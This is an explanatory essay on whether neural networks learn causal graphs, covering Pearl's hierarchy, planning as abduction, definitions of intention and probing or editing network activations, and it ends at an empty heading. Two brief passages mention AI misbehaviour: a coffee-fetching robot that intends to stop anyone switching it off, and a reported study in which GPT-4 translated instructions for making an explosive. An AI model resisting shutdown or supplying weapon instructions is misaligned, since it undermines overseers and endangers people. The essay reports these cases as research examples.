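# Do neural networks learn causal graphs that can explain actions?

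## What a causal graph says that statistics do not

A causal graph is a diagram of which things influence which. Its nodes stand for variables, such as air pressure or soil moisture, and its arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists use these graphs to work out what will happen when somebody changes one part of a system, which differs from predicting one part by observing another. The field began with the biologist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of its present form.

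An agent with a causal graph can reason back from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, learn by adjusting many numerical weights until their outputs fit their training data, and usually nobody writes a causal graph into them. Whether they learn one anyway involves three questions: whether a researcher can compute a causal model from a network's behaviour, whether the network encodes such a model in its internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs), and whether it uses that model to choose what it does. Answering yes to one does not settle the others, and all three depend on what a causal graph contains that a record of correlations lacks.

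### A barometer and a sprinkler

Take a garden with five variables, each of which is either true (1) or false (0):

- L, low air pressure, has probability 0.3.
- B, a low barometer reading, has probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is not.
- R, rain, has probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is not.
- S, the sprinkler being on, has probability 0.2 whatever the weather.
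- W, wet soil, is true exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on.

The causal graph has four arrows: L → B, L → R, R → W and S → W. It is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning every arrow has a direction and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. A node's parents are the variables with arrows into it, so the parents of W are R and S. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on the choice of variables, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Without rain among the variables, low pressure becomes a direct cause of wet soil.

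The graph also organises the statistics. The probability of any complete state of the garden is a product with one factor per variable, and each factor depends only on that variable's parents:

P(v) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Here that gives P(L) P(B | L) P(R | L) P(S) P(W | R, S). A full probability table for five yes-or-no variables needs 31 independent numbers, while these factors need ten. Statisticians call a graph that factorises a distribution this way a Bayesian network, and its arrows need not represent causes.

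They become causal when they also predict the results of interference. Pearl's notation do(X = x) stands for setting X to the value x from outside, which cuts the arrows into X and leaves every other mechanism as it was. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, call a Bayesian network causal if the following formula, the truncated factorisation, gives the right answer for every possible intervention:

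Setting the variables X to x gives the distribution P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ) for states v that agree with x, where the product is over the variables outside X. All other states have probability 0.

In practice one deletes the factor for whatever somebody has set and keeps the rest.

In the garden, the probability of rain is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The soil stays dry only when there is neither rain nor sprinkler, which has probability 0.69 × 0.8 = 0.552, so the probability of wet soil is P(W = 1) = 0.448. The barometer reads low with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the pressure is low in 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, of those cases. Given a low reading, the probability of rain rises from 0.31 to about 0.66, and the probability of wet soil rises from 0.448 to about 0.72.

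If somebody pushes the barometer's needle down by hand, the factor P(B | L) disappears. The reading then gives no information about the pressure, which is still low with probability 0.3, so P(W = 1 | do(B = 1)) = 0.448, the same as if nobody had touched the barometer. Turning on the sprinkler gives P(W = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 1. In the garden's records, a low barometer reading and a running sprinkler are both associated with wet soil, but a gardener who wants wet soil has reason to touch only the sprinkler.

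A correlation can suggest a harmful action. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical hospital where 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Doctors there prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that in this model appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Giving it to everyone because of the observed survival rates would kill people, since only 25% of patients would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it.

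### Equations behind the arrows

A causal graph with probabilities attached does not specify how each variable gets its value in a particular case. A structural causal model (SCM) does, using an equation that computes each variable from its parents and a background variable. The background variables stand for everything outside the model, and the SCM includes a probability distribution over them. In the garden example, the equation for wet soil is W = R or S. The equation for rain uses a background variable U, a random number between 0 and 1. When the pressure is low, it rains if U is below 0.8; otherwise, it rains if U is below 0.1. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant, so do(B = 1) replaces the barometer's equation with B = 1.

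A causal graph can represent feedback despite the ban on cycles, by giving each time step its own nodes. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of aspirin and headaches. Aspirin relieves a headache, and a headache is a reason to take aspirin, so a graph with one node for each would need arrows both ways. With separate nodes for morning, noon and afternoon, the loop becomes a chain from the morning's aspirin to the noon headache to the afternoon's aspirin. Because causes come before their effects, a cycle can arise only when at least one variable combines several points in time.

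### Why the records do not fix the arrows

Someone who had only the garden's records could not recover the whole graph. For pressure and barometer alone, the records contain four frequencies: 0.27 for low pressure with a low reading, 0.03 for low pressure without a low reading, 0.07 for a low reading without low pressure, and 0.63 for neither. We can produce these frequencies by drawing the pressure first and then the reading, with the probabilities from the list above. We can also produce them by drawing the reading first, low with probability 0.34, and then the pressure, low with probability 0.79 after a low reading and 0.045 after any other. Both methods work because P(L) P(B | L) and P(B) P(L | B) both equal P(L, B). More readings will therefore never show whether L → B or B → L is correct. Pushing the needle down would, because the pressure would then be low 30% of the time under L →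 B and 79% of the time under B → L.

The same thing happens with continuous quantities. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) gives the formulas for straight-line relations with normally distributed noise. Suppose Y is X plus independent noise, where X and the noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then X can also be written as half of Y plus noise that is independent of Y and has variance ½, and the joint distribution of X and Y is the same either way.

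Records of more than two variables partly constrain the directions of the arrows. In the garden, rain and the sprinkler are independent overall but dependent among wet cases. The sprinkler was on in 45% of all wet cases but only 20% of the wet cases with rain. From this pattern, an analyst who assumes that there are no hidden common causes and no accidental cancellations could infer that two arrows meet at W, R → W and S → W. The analyst could not determine the directions of the arrows connecting L, B and R, because L → B with L → R, the chain B → L → R and the chain R → L → B all fit the records exactly. These graphs are Markov equivalent, but they imply different effects of actions. If B → L → R were the true graph, forcing the barometer down would raise the chance of wet soil to 0.72.

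### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association is about what seeing one thing implies about another. Intervention is about what would happen if somebody acted on the system. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if some variable had been different.

| Level | Question about the garden | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The barometer reads low. How likely is wet soil? | about 0.72 |
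| Intervention | Somebody forces the barometer low. How likely is wet soil? | 0.448 |
| Counterfactual | The pressure was low and it rained. Would it have rained had the pressure not been low? | 0.125, with the rain equation above |

To answer the counterfactual question, we first infer what we can about the background variable U from what happened. Since it rained at low pressure, U was below 0.8, and one eighth of that range lies below 0.1, where it would have rained even without low pressure. (Pearl calls this inference the abduction step, but "abduction" can also mean reasoning from a goal to actions.) If we change the equation so that, when the pressure is not low, it rains if U is above 0.9, rain still has probability 0.8 at low pressure and 0.1 otherwise. Every observation and experiment therefore comes out as before, but the counterfactual answer drops from one eighth to zero.

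Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example. The recovery rate is 50% with or without a treatment, so a randomised trial finds no average effect. Two different SCMs fit this result. In the first, the treatment does nothing to anyone, and in the second, it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. If a patient took the treatment and died, the first SCM implies that they would have died anyway, while the second implies that they would have lived without it.

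Their causal hierarchy theorem shows how general this is. For a given true SCM, a higher level collapses to a lower one if every SCM that agrees with the true one on all lower-level questions also agrees with it on all higher-level questions. The theorem states that the SCMs for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so an SCM picked at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them. Answering a question at some level therefore requires knowledge from that level or a higher one.

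The garden can illustrate half of the proof. In a second version of it, a single hidden variable picks a complete state of all five variables, with the same probabilities as in the original, and each variable copies its own entry. The two gardens produce matching records, but in the second none of the five variables influences another, so turning on the sprinkler does not change the 0.448 probability that the soil is wet. For counterfactuals, the proof changes the equations slightly, in a way that no experiment can detect. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that counterfactuals can follow from interventions, as they do in a fully deterministic SCM, whereas interventions never follow from associations without assumptions.

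The theorem applies only without assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking it as a general verdict against causal inference. Someone who already has the garden's graph can use passive records to compute the effect of forcing the barometer. They take the chance of wet soil at each pressure, weight it by how common that pressure is, and add the results: 0.84 × 0.3 + 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.448. A known graph always permits such a calculation when all common causes are measured, but only sometimes when some are hidden. Bareinboim and colleagues give two SCMs with the same graph and the same observational data in which an intervention succeeds with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

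Some statisticians would reject the contrast between causal graphs and statistics. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that ordinary probability notation can express causal questions, provided that one model covers both the undisturbed system and the system after an intervention. In the garden example, one could add a variable F for "somebody is holding the needle" and write the answer as P(W = 1 | B = 1, F = 1), without the do operator. The paper is right about notation, but if F is 0 in every record, the data don't determine this probability. The modeller still has to use other knowledge to specify what holding the needle changes and what it doesn't.

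### Pearl's argument against statistical learners

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, used the hierarchy to argue that AI systems cannot learn the effects of interventions just by tuning their parameters to incoming data. He held that such data contain only associations, which cannot settle questions about interventions "regardless of how big the data". A network trained on sales records can therefore predict that customers who buy toothpaste will buy floss, but it has no basis for predicting what happens if the shop doubles its prices. Pearl argued that any system stays at the level of association if it optimises a property of the observed data without reference to anything outside them. He therefore rejected the defence that deep learning does more than fit curves because it also tries to avoid fitting the data too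 closely.

This is correct for a network that trains only on the garden's undisturbed records, without helpful assumptions. It could learn that the chance of wet soil after a low reading is exactly 0.72, but its predictions would be no better with L → B than with B → L. The argument's weak point is the premise that a learner's data contain only associations.

That premise is false for systems that act while they learn. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards, at the level of intervention. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places the simpler problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs at the same level. Pearl rates reinforcement learning slightly lower. In an interview recorded in Mackenzie's *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), he estimated that it reaches "level one and three-fourths".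 He said a chess program can learn from many games that one move wins more often than another, but without a causal model it cannot infer anything from this about a move it has never tried, or about the joint effect of two actions it has tried only separately.

In the same interview, Pearl made a larger concession, about language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. He had asked ChatGPT a textbook question about whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen would have lived if one of them had held fire. After some prompting, it answered correctly that the other rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner. Pearl told Mackenzie that the hierarchy's restrictions no longer held for such systems, because text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, and expected it to need prompting again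 for a problem with the same structure about inoculations.

The 2018 argument confused how data reach a learner with what the data are about. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to the reader of a scientific paper, who learns from experiments even though somebody else performed them. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) makes the same reply to Pearl. If the garden's log includes entries such as "pushed the needle down by hand, soil stayed dry", a network that only reads the log still receives evidence about do(B = 1), and the hierarchy theorem no longer rules out its learning the right arrow. The theorem doesn't establish what the network will learn from those entries. The network might memorize the sentences, or it might learn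 a mechanism that also gives the right answer for a combination of barometer and sprinkler settings that nobody in the log ever tried.

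## Reasoning back from a goal to an action, and explaining it

A gardener might want to explain why the soil is wet or work out how to make it wet. Both tasks require reasoning against the arrows of the causal graph, from an effect to its possible causes. Researchers call both kinds of reasoning abduction.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term "abduction" for the first kind. In a lecture manuscript transcribed on FromThePage, he used it for the reasoning by which people set up a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his schema: we observe a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. For example, wet soil is a reason to suspect rain. It is also a reason to suspect the sprinkler, so the schema yields only candidate explanations. Harry Frankfurt objected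 in 1958 that the schema can't describe how anyone arrives at a new idea, because A already appears in the second premise. Philosophers now mostly use "abduction" for judging which available explanation is best.

Frankfurt's objection matters less for computer programs, because the programmer lists in advance what the program may assume. *A Decision-Theoretic Abductive Basis for Planning* (Poole and Kanazawa, 1994) defines an explanation as a set of these assumptions that is consistent with the known facts and, together with them, logically implies the thing to be explained. If that thing is a goal and the assumptions are actions, the explanation is a plan.

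### A plan as a proof

Stone (1998), in *Abductive Planning with Sensing*, writes the planning problem as

T, I, P ⊢ G

Here T is a theory of what actions cause, I describes the initial facts, P lists the actions that the planner assumes will occur, and G is the goal. The symbol ⊢ means that the formulas on its left prove the one on its right. The planner starts with T, I and G and searches for P. In the garden, T might contain the rule that turning on a connected sprinkler wets the soil, and the initial facts in I might include that the sprinkler is connected. If the planner then assumes that the gardener turns the sprinkler on, it can prove that the soil will be wet, and this proof is the gardener's reason to act.

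Not every P that would complete a proof is something an agent can do. In Stone's example, one of two packages is a bomb, and dunking the bomb in a toilet defuses it. "Dunk whichever package is the bomb" would work, but an agent that doesn't know which package is the bomb can't choose to do that. P must therefore name particular actions that are the same in every case the agent considers possible, so the agent has to dunk both packages.

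An agent with a bomb detector can plan to use the detector and then dunk the package with the bomb, even though it doesn't yet know which package that is. Stone accounts for this by defining what an agent can achieve in stages. An agent can achieve G in zero steps if it knows that G holds. It can achieve G in n + 1 steps if there is a particular action that it knows will leave it able to achieve G in n steps. Using the detector meets this condition because the agent already knows that it will learn from the result which package to dunk.

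### Goal regression

Stone's formula defines a plan but not a method for finding one. A common method is goal regression, a form of backward chaining. *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock, 1998) traces it back at least to Aristotle. The planner thinks of an action that would achieve the goal under certain circumstances, makes those circumstances the new goal, and repeats this until the circumstances already hold.

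The lecture slides by Nau (2022), in *Automated Planning and Acting*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Choose an action a that could come last in a plan for the goal g. It must make some part of g true, and g must not be false in any part once a is done.
2. Work out what has to hold before a, which is g′ = pre(a) ∪ (g − eff(a)). Here pre(a) is what the action requires and eff(a) is what it makes true.
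3. If g′ already holds, stop. Otherwise, treat g′ as the goal and go back to step 1.

In one of Nau's set-ups, an empty robot is at dock 2, a container is at dock 1, and the goal is to have the robot at dock 3 carrying the container. Loading the container at dock 1 can't be the last action, because it would leave the robot at dock 1. Moving from dock 1 to dock 3 can be, and the search may then run as follows:

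| Current goal | Action chosen | What must hold before it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot at dock 3 with the container | Move from dock 1 to dock 3 | Robot at dock 1 with the container |
| Robot at dock 1 with the container | Load the container at dock 1 | Empty robot at dock 1, container at dock 1 |
| Empty robot at dock 1, container at dock 1 | Move from dock 2 to dock 1 | Empty robot at dock 2, container at dock 1 |

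The last entry describes the initial state, so the search ends. The robot then performs the three actions from the bottom of the table to the top.

Working backward can make the search smaller. In another of Nau's examples, a robot could begin with any of seven actions, but only two actions could end with it at dock 3. This advantage disappears when there are many docks, because the robot could arrive from any of them. Most planners then leave the departure dock unspecified until a later step determines it.

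Goals with several parts are harder to plan for. Suppose two robots must swap docks and each dock holds only one robot. Planning for each robot separately gives two one-step plans, but each robot blocks the other. The combined plan needs an extra step, in which one robot waits at a third dock. Planners detect such conflicts using causal links, which record the later step or goal that each step serves. Pollock describes the function of these links as "essentially explanatory". If somebody asks why the robot went to dock 1, the link shows that it went there to load the container. This explanation is reliable because the planner added the step for that purpose.

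### Choosing some assumptions and leaving others to chance

So far, we have assumed that actions always work. Poole and Kanazawa consider a "pesky" blocks world where an attempt to put one block on another succeeds with probability 0.8, drops the block on the table with probability 0.15, and topples the tower with probability 0.05. A planner that could assume anything would assume success, so they divide the assumptions into controllable ones, such as which move to attempt, and uncontrollable ones, such as whether the attempt succeeds. Only the uncontrollable ones have probabilities.

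Diagnosis and planning treat these assumptions differently. A diagnosis looks for the assumptions most likely to be true given an observation. A planner chooses only the controllable assumptions and adds up the probabilities of all the uncontrollable circumstances u in which the choice would achieve the goal:

best plan = the P that maximises Σᵤ P(u) × [T, I, P, u ⊢ G]

The bracket is 1 if the proof succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. In the blocks world, an attempt to put block b on block a succeeds with probability 0.8. Block b can also end up on the table, by a drop or a topple, with total probability 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. When outcomes differ in value, the planner maximises expected utility instead, so it can weigh a slower, careful move against a quick one that fails more often.

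The garden example shows what goes wrong without the division. Among all complete states with wet soil, the most probable has low pressure, a low barometer reading, rain and the sprinkler off, and it accounts for 0.1728/0.448, or about 39%, of wet cases. The second most probable, with the sprinkler on and none of the other three, accounts for about 25%. The first state is the best single diagnosis of wet soil, but using it as a plan would require the gardener to lower the air pressure and keep the sprinkler off. The gardener can do only the second, which reduces the chance of wet soil from 0.448 to 0.31.

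### Treating a goal as an observation

Considering only what the gardener can move does not remove every error. The gardener can reach both the needle and the sprinkler. Suppose they search the records for wet soil and ask which setting was more common:

P(B = 1 | W = 1) = 0.2464/0.448 = 0.55

P(S = 1 | W = 1) = 0.2/0.448 ≈ 0.45

These numbers wrongly favour pushing the needle down, partly because low readings are more common than running sprinklers (34% of all records compared with 20%). Comparing P(W = 1 | B = 1), which is 0.72, with P(W = 1 | S = 1), which is 1, removes that distortion and favours the sprinkler.

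Conditioning still attributes the pressure's effect to the barometer, though, and this can change the decision. Suppose wet soil is worth 1 to the gardener, turning on the sprinkler subtracts 0.4, and pushing the barometer needle subtracts nothing. Under conditioning, pushing the needle has an expected value of 0.72 and turning on the sprinkler has 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the gardener pushes the needle. The do-operator cuts the arrow from pressure to barometer, which lowers the value of pushing the needle to 0.448, so the gardener turns on the sprinkler instead.

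Thórisson and Talbot (2018) discuss a case with the same structure in *Abduction, Deduction & Causal-Relational Models*. They propose a system that runs each learned rule forward to predict and backward to plan, and deletes the rules that fail in either role. A rule that links two effects of one cause works for prediction but fails as a plan. Running the rule backward helps only once the agent acts on it and sees the result. In another of their examples, somebody always presses two buttons together and a light comes on, and reasoning alone cannot show which button matters.

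Conditioning on the goal does work in a suitably altered graph. This is the idea behind planning as probabilistic inference: one cuts the arrows into the action variables, gives each action a prior probability, pretends to have observed the goal, and computes how probable each action has become:

P(a | G) = P(G | do(a)) P(a) / Σₐ′ P(G | do(a′)) P(a′)

If all actions start out equally probable, the one with the highest posterior probability is also the most likely to achieve the goal. In the garden example, suppose nothing influences the needle or the sprinkler, and each is equally likely to be in either setting. Conditioning on wet soil leaves the probability of a low needle at 0.5 and raises the probability of a running sprinkler from 0.5 to 0.5/0.655, or about 0.76. The gardener should then choose the most probable setting, because drawing one at random from the posterior would leave the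 sprinkler off 24% of the time.

Poole and Kanazawa get the same protection by not allowing any assumption to be the consequence of a rule. A controllable variable therefore has no causes inside the model, so choosing its value gives no information about anything upstream. The barometer reading has a cause, so it could not be controllable, and a modeller would have to add "somebody pushes the needle" as a separate variable. The uncontrollable assumptions correspond to an SCM's background variables. *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic* (Finzi and Lukasiewicz, 2012) makes the connection explicit by translating Poole's closely related independent choice logic into Pearl's causal models.

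### Explaining an event

Suppose the sprinkler was on and the soil was wet. Would the soil have been wet without the sprinkler? Pearl computes the answer in three steps:

1. Abduction, in Pearl's sense, updates the background variables, as in the earlier question about rain. A running sprinkler wets the soil whatever the weather, so these observations reveal nothing about rain, which keeps its probability of 0.31.
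2. Action changes the model by setting S to 0.
3. Prediction runs the changed model with the updated background variables. The soil is now wet only if it rained, so the answer is 0.31.

The first step matters more with other evidence. If the barometer also read low, rain was more likely and the answer is 0.66. If nobody checked the sprinkler and we know only that the soil was wet, the answer is 0.31/0.448, or about 0.69.

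These probabilities show how much the wet soil depended on the sprinkler, but an explanation also has to give the person asking something new. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, therefore define explanation relative to what that person knows. For someone who knows the causal model but not all the facts, X = x explains a fact under four conditions:

- The person already accepts the fact.
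- In every situation the person considers possible where X = x is true, it is a cause of the fact.
- No smaller part of X = x would do.
- The person considers it possible that X = x is true and possible that it is false.

"The sprinkler was on" explains wet soil to someone who sees it and knows nothing about the sprinkler or the weather, but not to someone who watched the sprinkler running, because that person already knew. The definition also follows the direction of the arrows. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, even though we can calculate either from the other.

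The second condition needs a definition of "cause" that works even when another event would have produced the same effect. If it rained while the sprinkler was on, removing either one would still leave the soil wet, so a simple counterfactual test would count neither as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition allows the test to hold other variables at chosen values, within limits. With the rain set to "off", the soil is wet only if the sprinkler is on, so the sprinkler counts as a cause. The rain counts as a cause by the same reasoning.

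Many everyday explanations satisfy the second condition in most situations but not all. In an example Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, somebody explains Victoria's tan by her holiday in the Canary Islands. But she might have found no sun there and used a tanning salon. If the chance that it was sunny is 0.9, the holiday is a partial explanation with "goodness" 0.9.

### Explaining an action by what it was for

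"Why did the gardener turn on the sprinkler?" usually asks for a purpose, such as getting the soil wet. The sprinkler also wets the garden path, and a causal graph has arrows from the sprinkler to both. To separate the purpose from the side effect, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask what the agent would have preferred if the outcome had not depended on the action. An agent who does a intends to affect the outcomes O if some alternative a′ satisfies

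EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it)

and no smaller set of outcomes does. EU is expected utility by the agent's own beliefs.

With the costs used above, turning on the sprinkler is worth 0.6 and leaving it alone is worth 0.448. If the soil were going to be wet anyway, leaving the sprinkler alone would be worth 1, so the gardener intended to affect the soil. If only the path were going to be wet anyway, leaving the sprinkler alone would still be worth 0.448, so the wet path was a side effect.

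Whether someone intended an outcome depends on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both outcomes if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job that pays the same and would please his parents. Explaining an action therefore often means explaining why the person chose it over a particular alternative.

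What a person intended also depends on how finely the graph divides the world. In a version of the trolley problem, a person pulls a lever so that a runaway trolley hits a man on a side track, and the collision stops the trolley from killing five others. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, the person intended the collision but not the death, whereas if one variable covers both, the person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and conclude that intention is relative to a model.

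In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) keep the central test but apply it to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. They found that the 2018 definition could count an outcome as intended when the agent had no influence over it. In their example, a recommendation system aims to keep a user watching, and the best case for that goal is that the user falls asleep with the app running. The system can't make this happen, yet under the 2018 definition it is the only form of watching that the system intends. Under the new definition, an agent intends an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

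The new test also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off first, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed.

Ward and colleagues then replace the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to inspect, with a test of behaviour. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the test agrees with the definition based on beliefs if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when doing so makes it strictly better off.

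They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained only on such levels kept running to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course.

The test gives less clear results for language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the prompt added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence was not a clean intervention on the user's knowledge, because it also named the explosive in plain English. That may have changed how GPT-4 classified the request or weighed helpfulness against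 harm.

### Explaining a trained agent with a hand-drawn graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that answers "why?" and "why not?" questions about agents trained by model-free reinforcement learning. Such agents learn a policy without first learning a separate model of their environment. The system adds such a model, called an action influence model. It is an SCM with an action attached to each arrow, so a variable can have a different equation for each action that affects it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes this as a collection of SCMs, one for each action.

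The researchers draw the graph by hand. The system stores the agent's experiences during training and fits the equations to them by regression. Their main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. To explain an action, the system follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the variables that bring reward, and reports the beginning and end of the chain. For a "why not?" question, it also simulates the alternative and reports the differences. When a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the system answers that having more supply depots serves the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. It reaches this answer by comparing the one depot the agent has with the three it would have when building barracks became the better choice.

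In a study with 120 people, those who received these explanations predicted the agent's next action better, and were more satisfied with the explanations, than those who received the baseline explanations. The effect on trust was not statistically significant. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) criticises the equations for predicting the agent's actions poorly. A follow-up to the original work, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds decision trees that represent the agent's policy. It also draws on 240 explanations of agents' behaviour written by 30 people. Most of these referred to a later action that the current one made possible, so the new system mentions such actions too. It did better than two baselines in a study with 90 people. Another weakness of the original work was that the graph was drawn by hand. *A Survey of Explainable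 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes later versions that need no prior knowledge of the causal structure.

But learning the graph from data would not make these explanations evidence about the network, because they depend on the graph, the equations, the current state and the action, not on the network's activations. Two agents with different internal workings would get the same explanation for the same action in the same state. The graph describes how depots contribute to victory in StarCraft II, and the phrase "because it is more desirable" attributes this knowledge to the agent. Users' better predictions show that the attribution is useful, but it would also be useful for any other agent that plays the game sensibly.

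### Good actions without backward reasoning

A graph that explains an action by its purpose must include the action, the alternatives and something the agent values. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Such a path does not guarantee intent, because the equations along it may give the outcome no weight in the decision. The variables must also distinguish the purpose from its side effects. The graph must represent the agent's own beliefs about what causes what, even if they are false. For example, a gardener who believes that barometers bring rain may push the needle down to wet the soil. The true graph of the garden would make this action look pointless.

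The graph must be the agent's own, but an agent may have no graph at all. Suppose the gardener can see the barometer before deciding whether to turn on the sprinkler. After a low reading, leaving the sprinkler alone is worth 0.72 and turning it on is worth 0.6. After any other reading, leaving it alone is worth only about 0.31. The best policy is therefore to leave the sprinkler alone if the reading is low and turn it on otherwise. Working out this two-row table requires the garden's probabilities, but a machine can follow it without representing pressure, rain or soil. Poole and Kanazawa describe agents of this kind, which have no memory and only react to their sensors. Their planner chooses an action in advance for every combination of sensor readings, and the agent looks up the action for its current readings.

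Training could produce such a table by trial and error, keeping the rows that earned reward. The causal graph would then explain why training kept each row, but the agent would not reason backward when it acted. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test wouldn't necessarily detect the lack of backward reasoning. If the agent had a soil sensor and the table had a third row for soil that is already wet, the test would count the agent as intending wet soil. Some trained networks do reason backward from a goal, but choosing good actions is not enough to show that a network does so.

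The two kinds of agent can act differently in a new situation. If somebody visibly pushes the needle down, an agent that reasons with the graph will ignore the reading and turn on the sprinkler, because 0.6 is more than 0.448. An agent that uses the two-row table will leave the sprinkler off. A designer could add a row for this case, but a complete table doubles in size with every yes-or-no input, and with 30 inputs it has more than a billion rows. An agent that chooses well in many combinations of inputs it has never seen is therefore unlikely to be relying on stored answers alone, although it might be using some shortcut other than a causal graph.

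## How to tell whether a network contains a causal graph

A trained network is a causal system. Each unit computes its activation from earlier activations, and we can set a unit to a chosen value and observe the effect on later ones. In every feedforward network, drawing an arrow for each such dependence gives a directed acyclic graph. Even a network that only stores the gardener's two-row table has one, so having such a graph is not evidence that a network has learned how the garden works.

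The causal graph in question describes the outside world, with nodes such as air pressure and rain. The network would have to encode this graph in its activations. The network's own computation forms a second graph, whose arrows can point the opposite way. Air pressure moves a barometer, but a network that estimates the pressure from the barometer computes the pressure from the reading. Researchers still need the network's own graph, because they look for an encoded graph of the world by recording and changing activations.

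### Three standards of evidence

The weakest evidence is a causal model that a researcher computes from the network's behaviour. If an agent chooses well in enough different situations, a researcher can infer the causal model that fits its choices, and Richens and Everitt's theorem gives conditions for this. But a large enough table of stored decisions would also pass this test, although it contains no graph. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that such theorems do not show how an agent encodes anything.

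Better evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To test for information about air pressure, a researcher runs the network on many days when the pressure is known, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the pressure from them. If the probe also succeeds on new days, the activations carry information about pressure. A second probe might predict rain, but the two together would not show whether the network represents an arrow between pressure and rain. To train a probe for the arrow itself, a researcher needs a network that deals with many systems, some with the arrow and some without, because the probe can only learn the difference from examples of both.

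A probe can also find information that the network never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) proves this by constructing a small network in which a probe succeeds on activations that don't affect the output. It is also a mistake to treat a successful probe as evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's later outputs from its current activations, but counting in twos doesn't require planning.

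The best evidence of the three comes from editing the encoded model and checking that behaviour changes as the edited graph predicts. Suppose a network controls the sprinkler and, like the gardener, leaves it off after a low barometer reading. If a researcher could delete the encoded arrow from pressure to barometer, a low reading would no longer be a sign of rain in the edited model, so the network should turn the sprinkler on.

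Edits to a network's activations are called internal interventions, and researchers make them in three main ways. Ablation removes some activations, usually by setting them to zero or to an average. Activation patching replaces them with activations from a run on another input. Steering shifts them in a chosen direction. Ablation gives the least specific evidence, because a worse output shows that the network needed those activations but doesn't show what they represented.

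An edit is more informative when it tests a specific prediction and is compared with a control. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 language models the beginning of a sentence about someone who handles financial records, where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. Removing the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

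Even a successful edit needs interpreting, because an intervention on the network may not correspond to an intervention on the world. Suppose a researcher patches in the activations for a low barometer reading. If the edit represents observing a low reading, the network should predict rain, but if it represents somebody pushing the needle down, the prediction should stay the same. The researcher has to decide in advance which of these the edit represents.

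### Criteria for a world model

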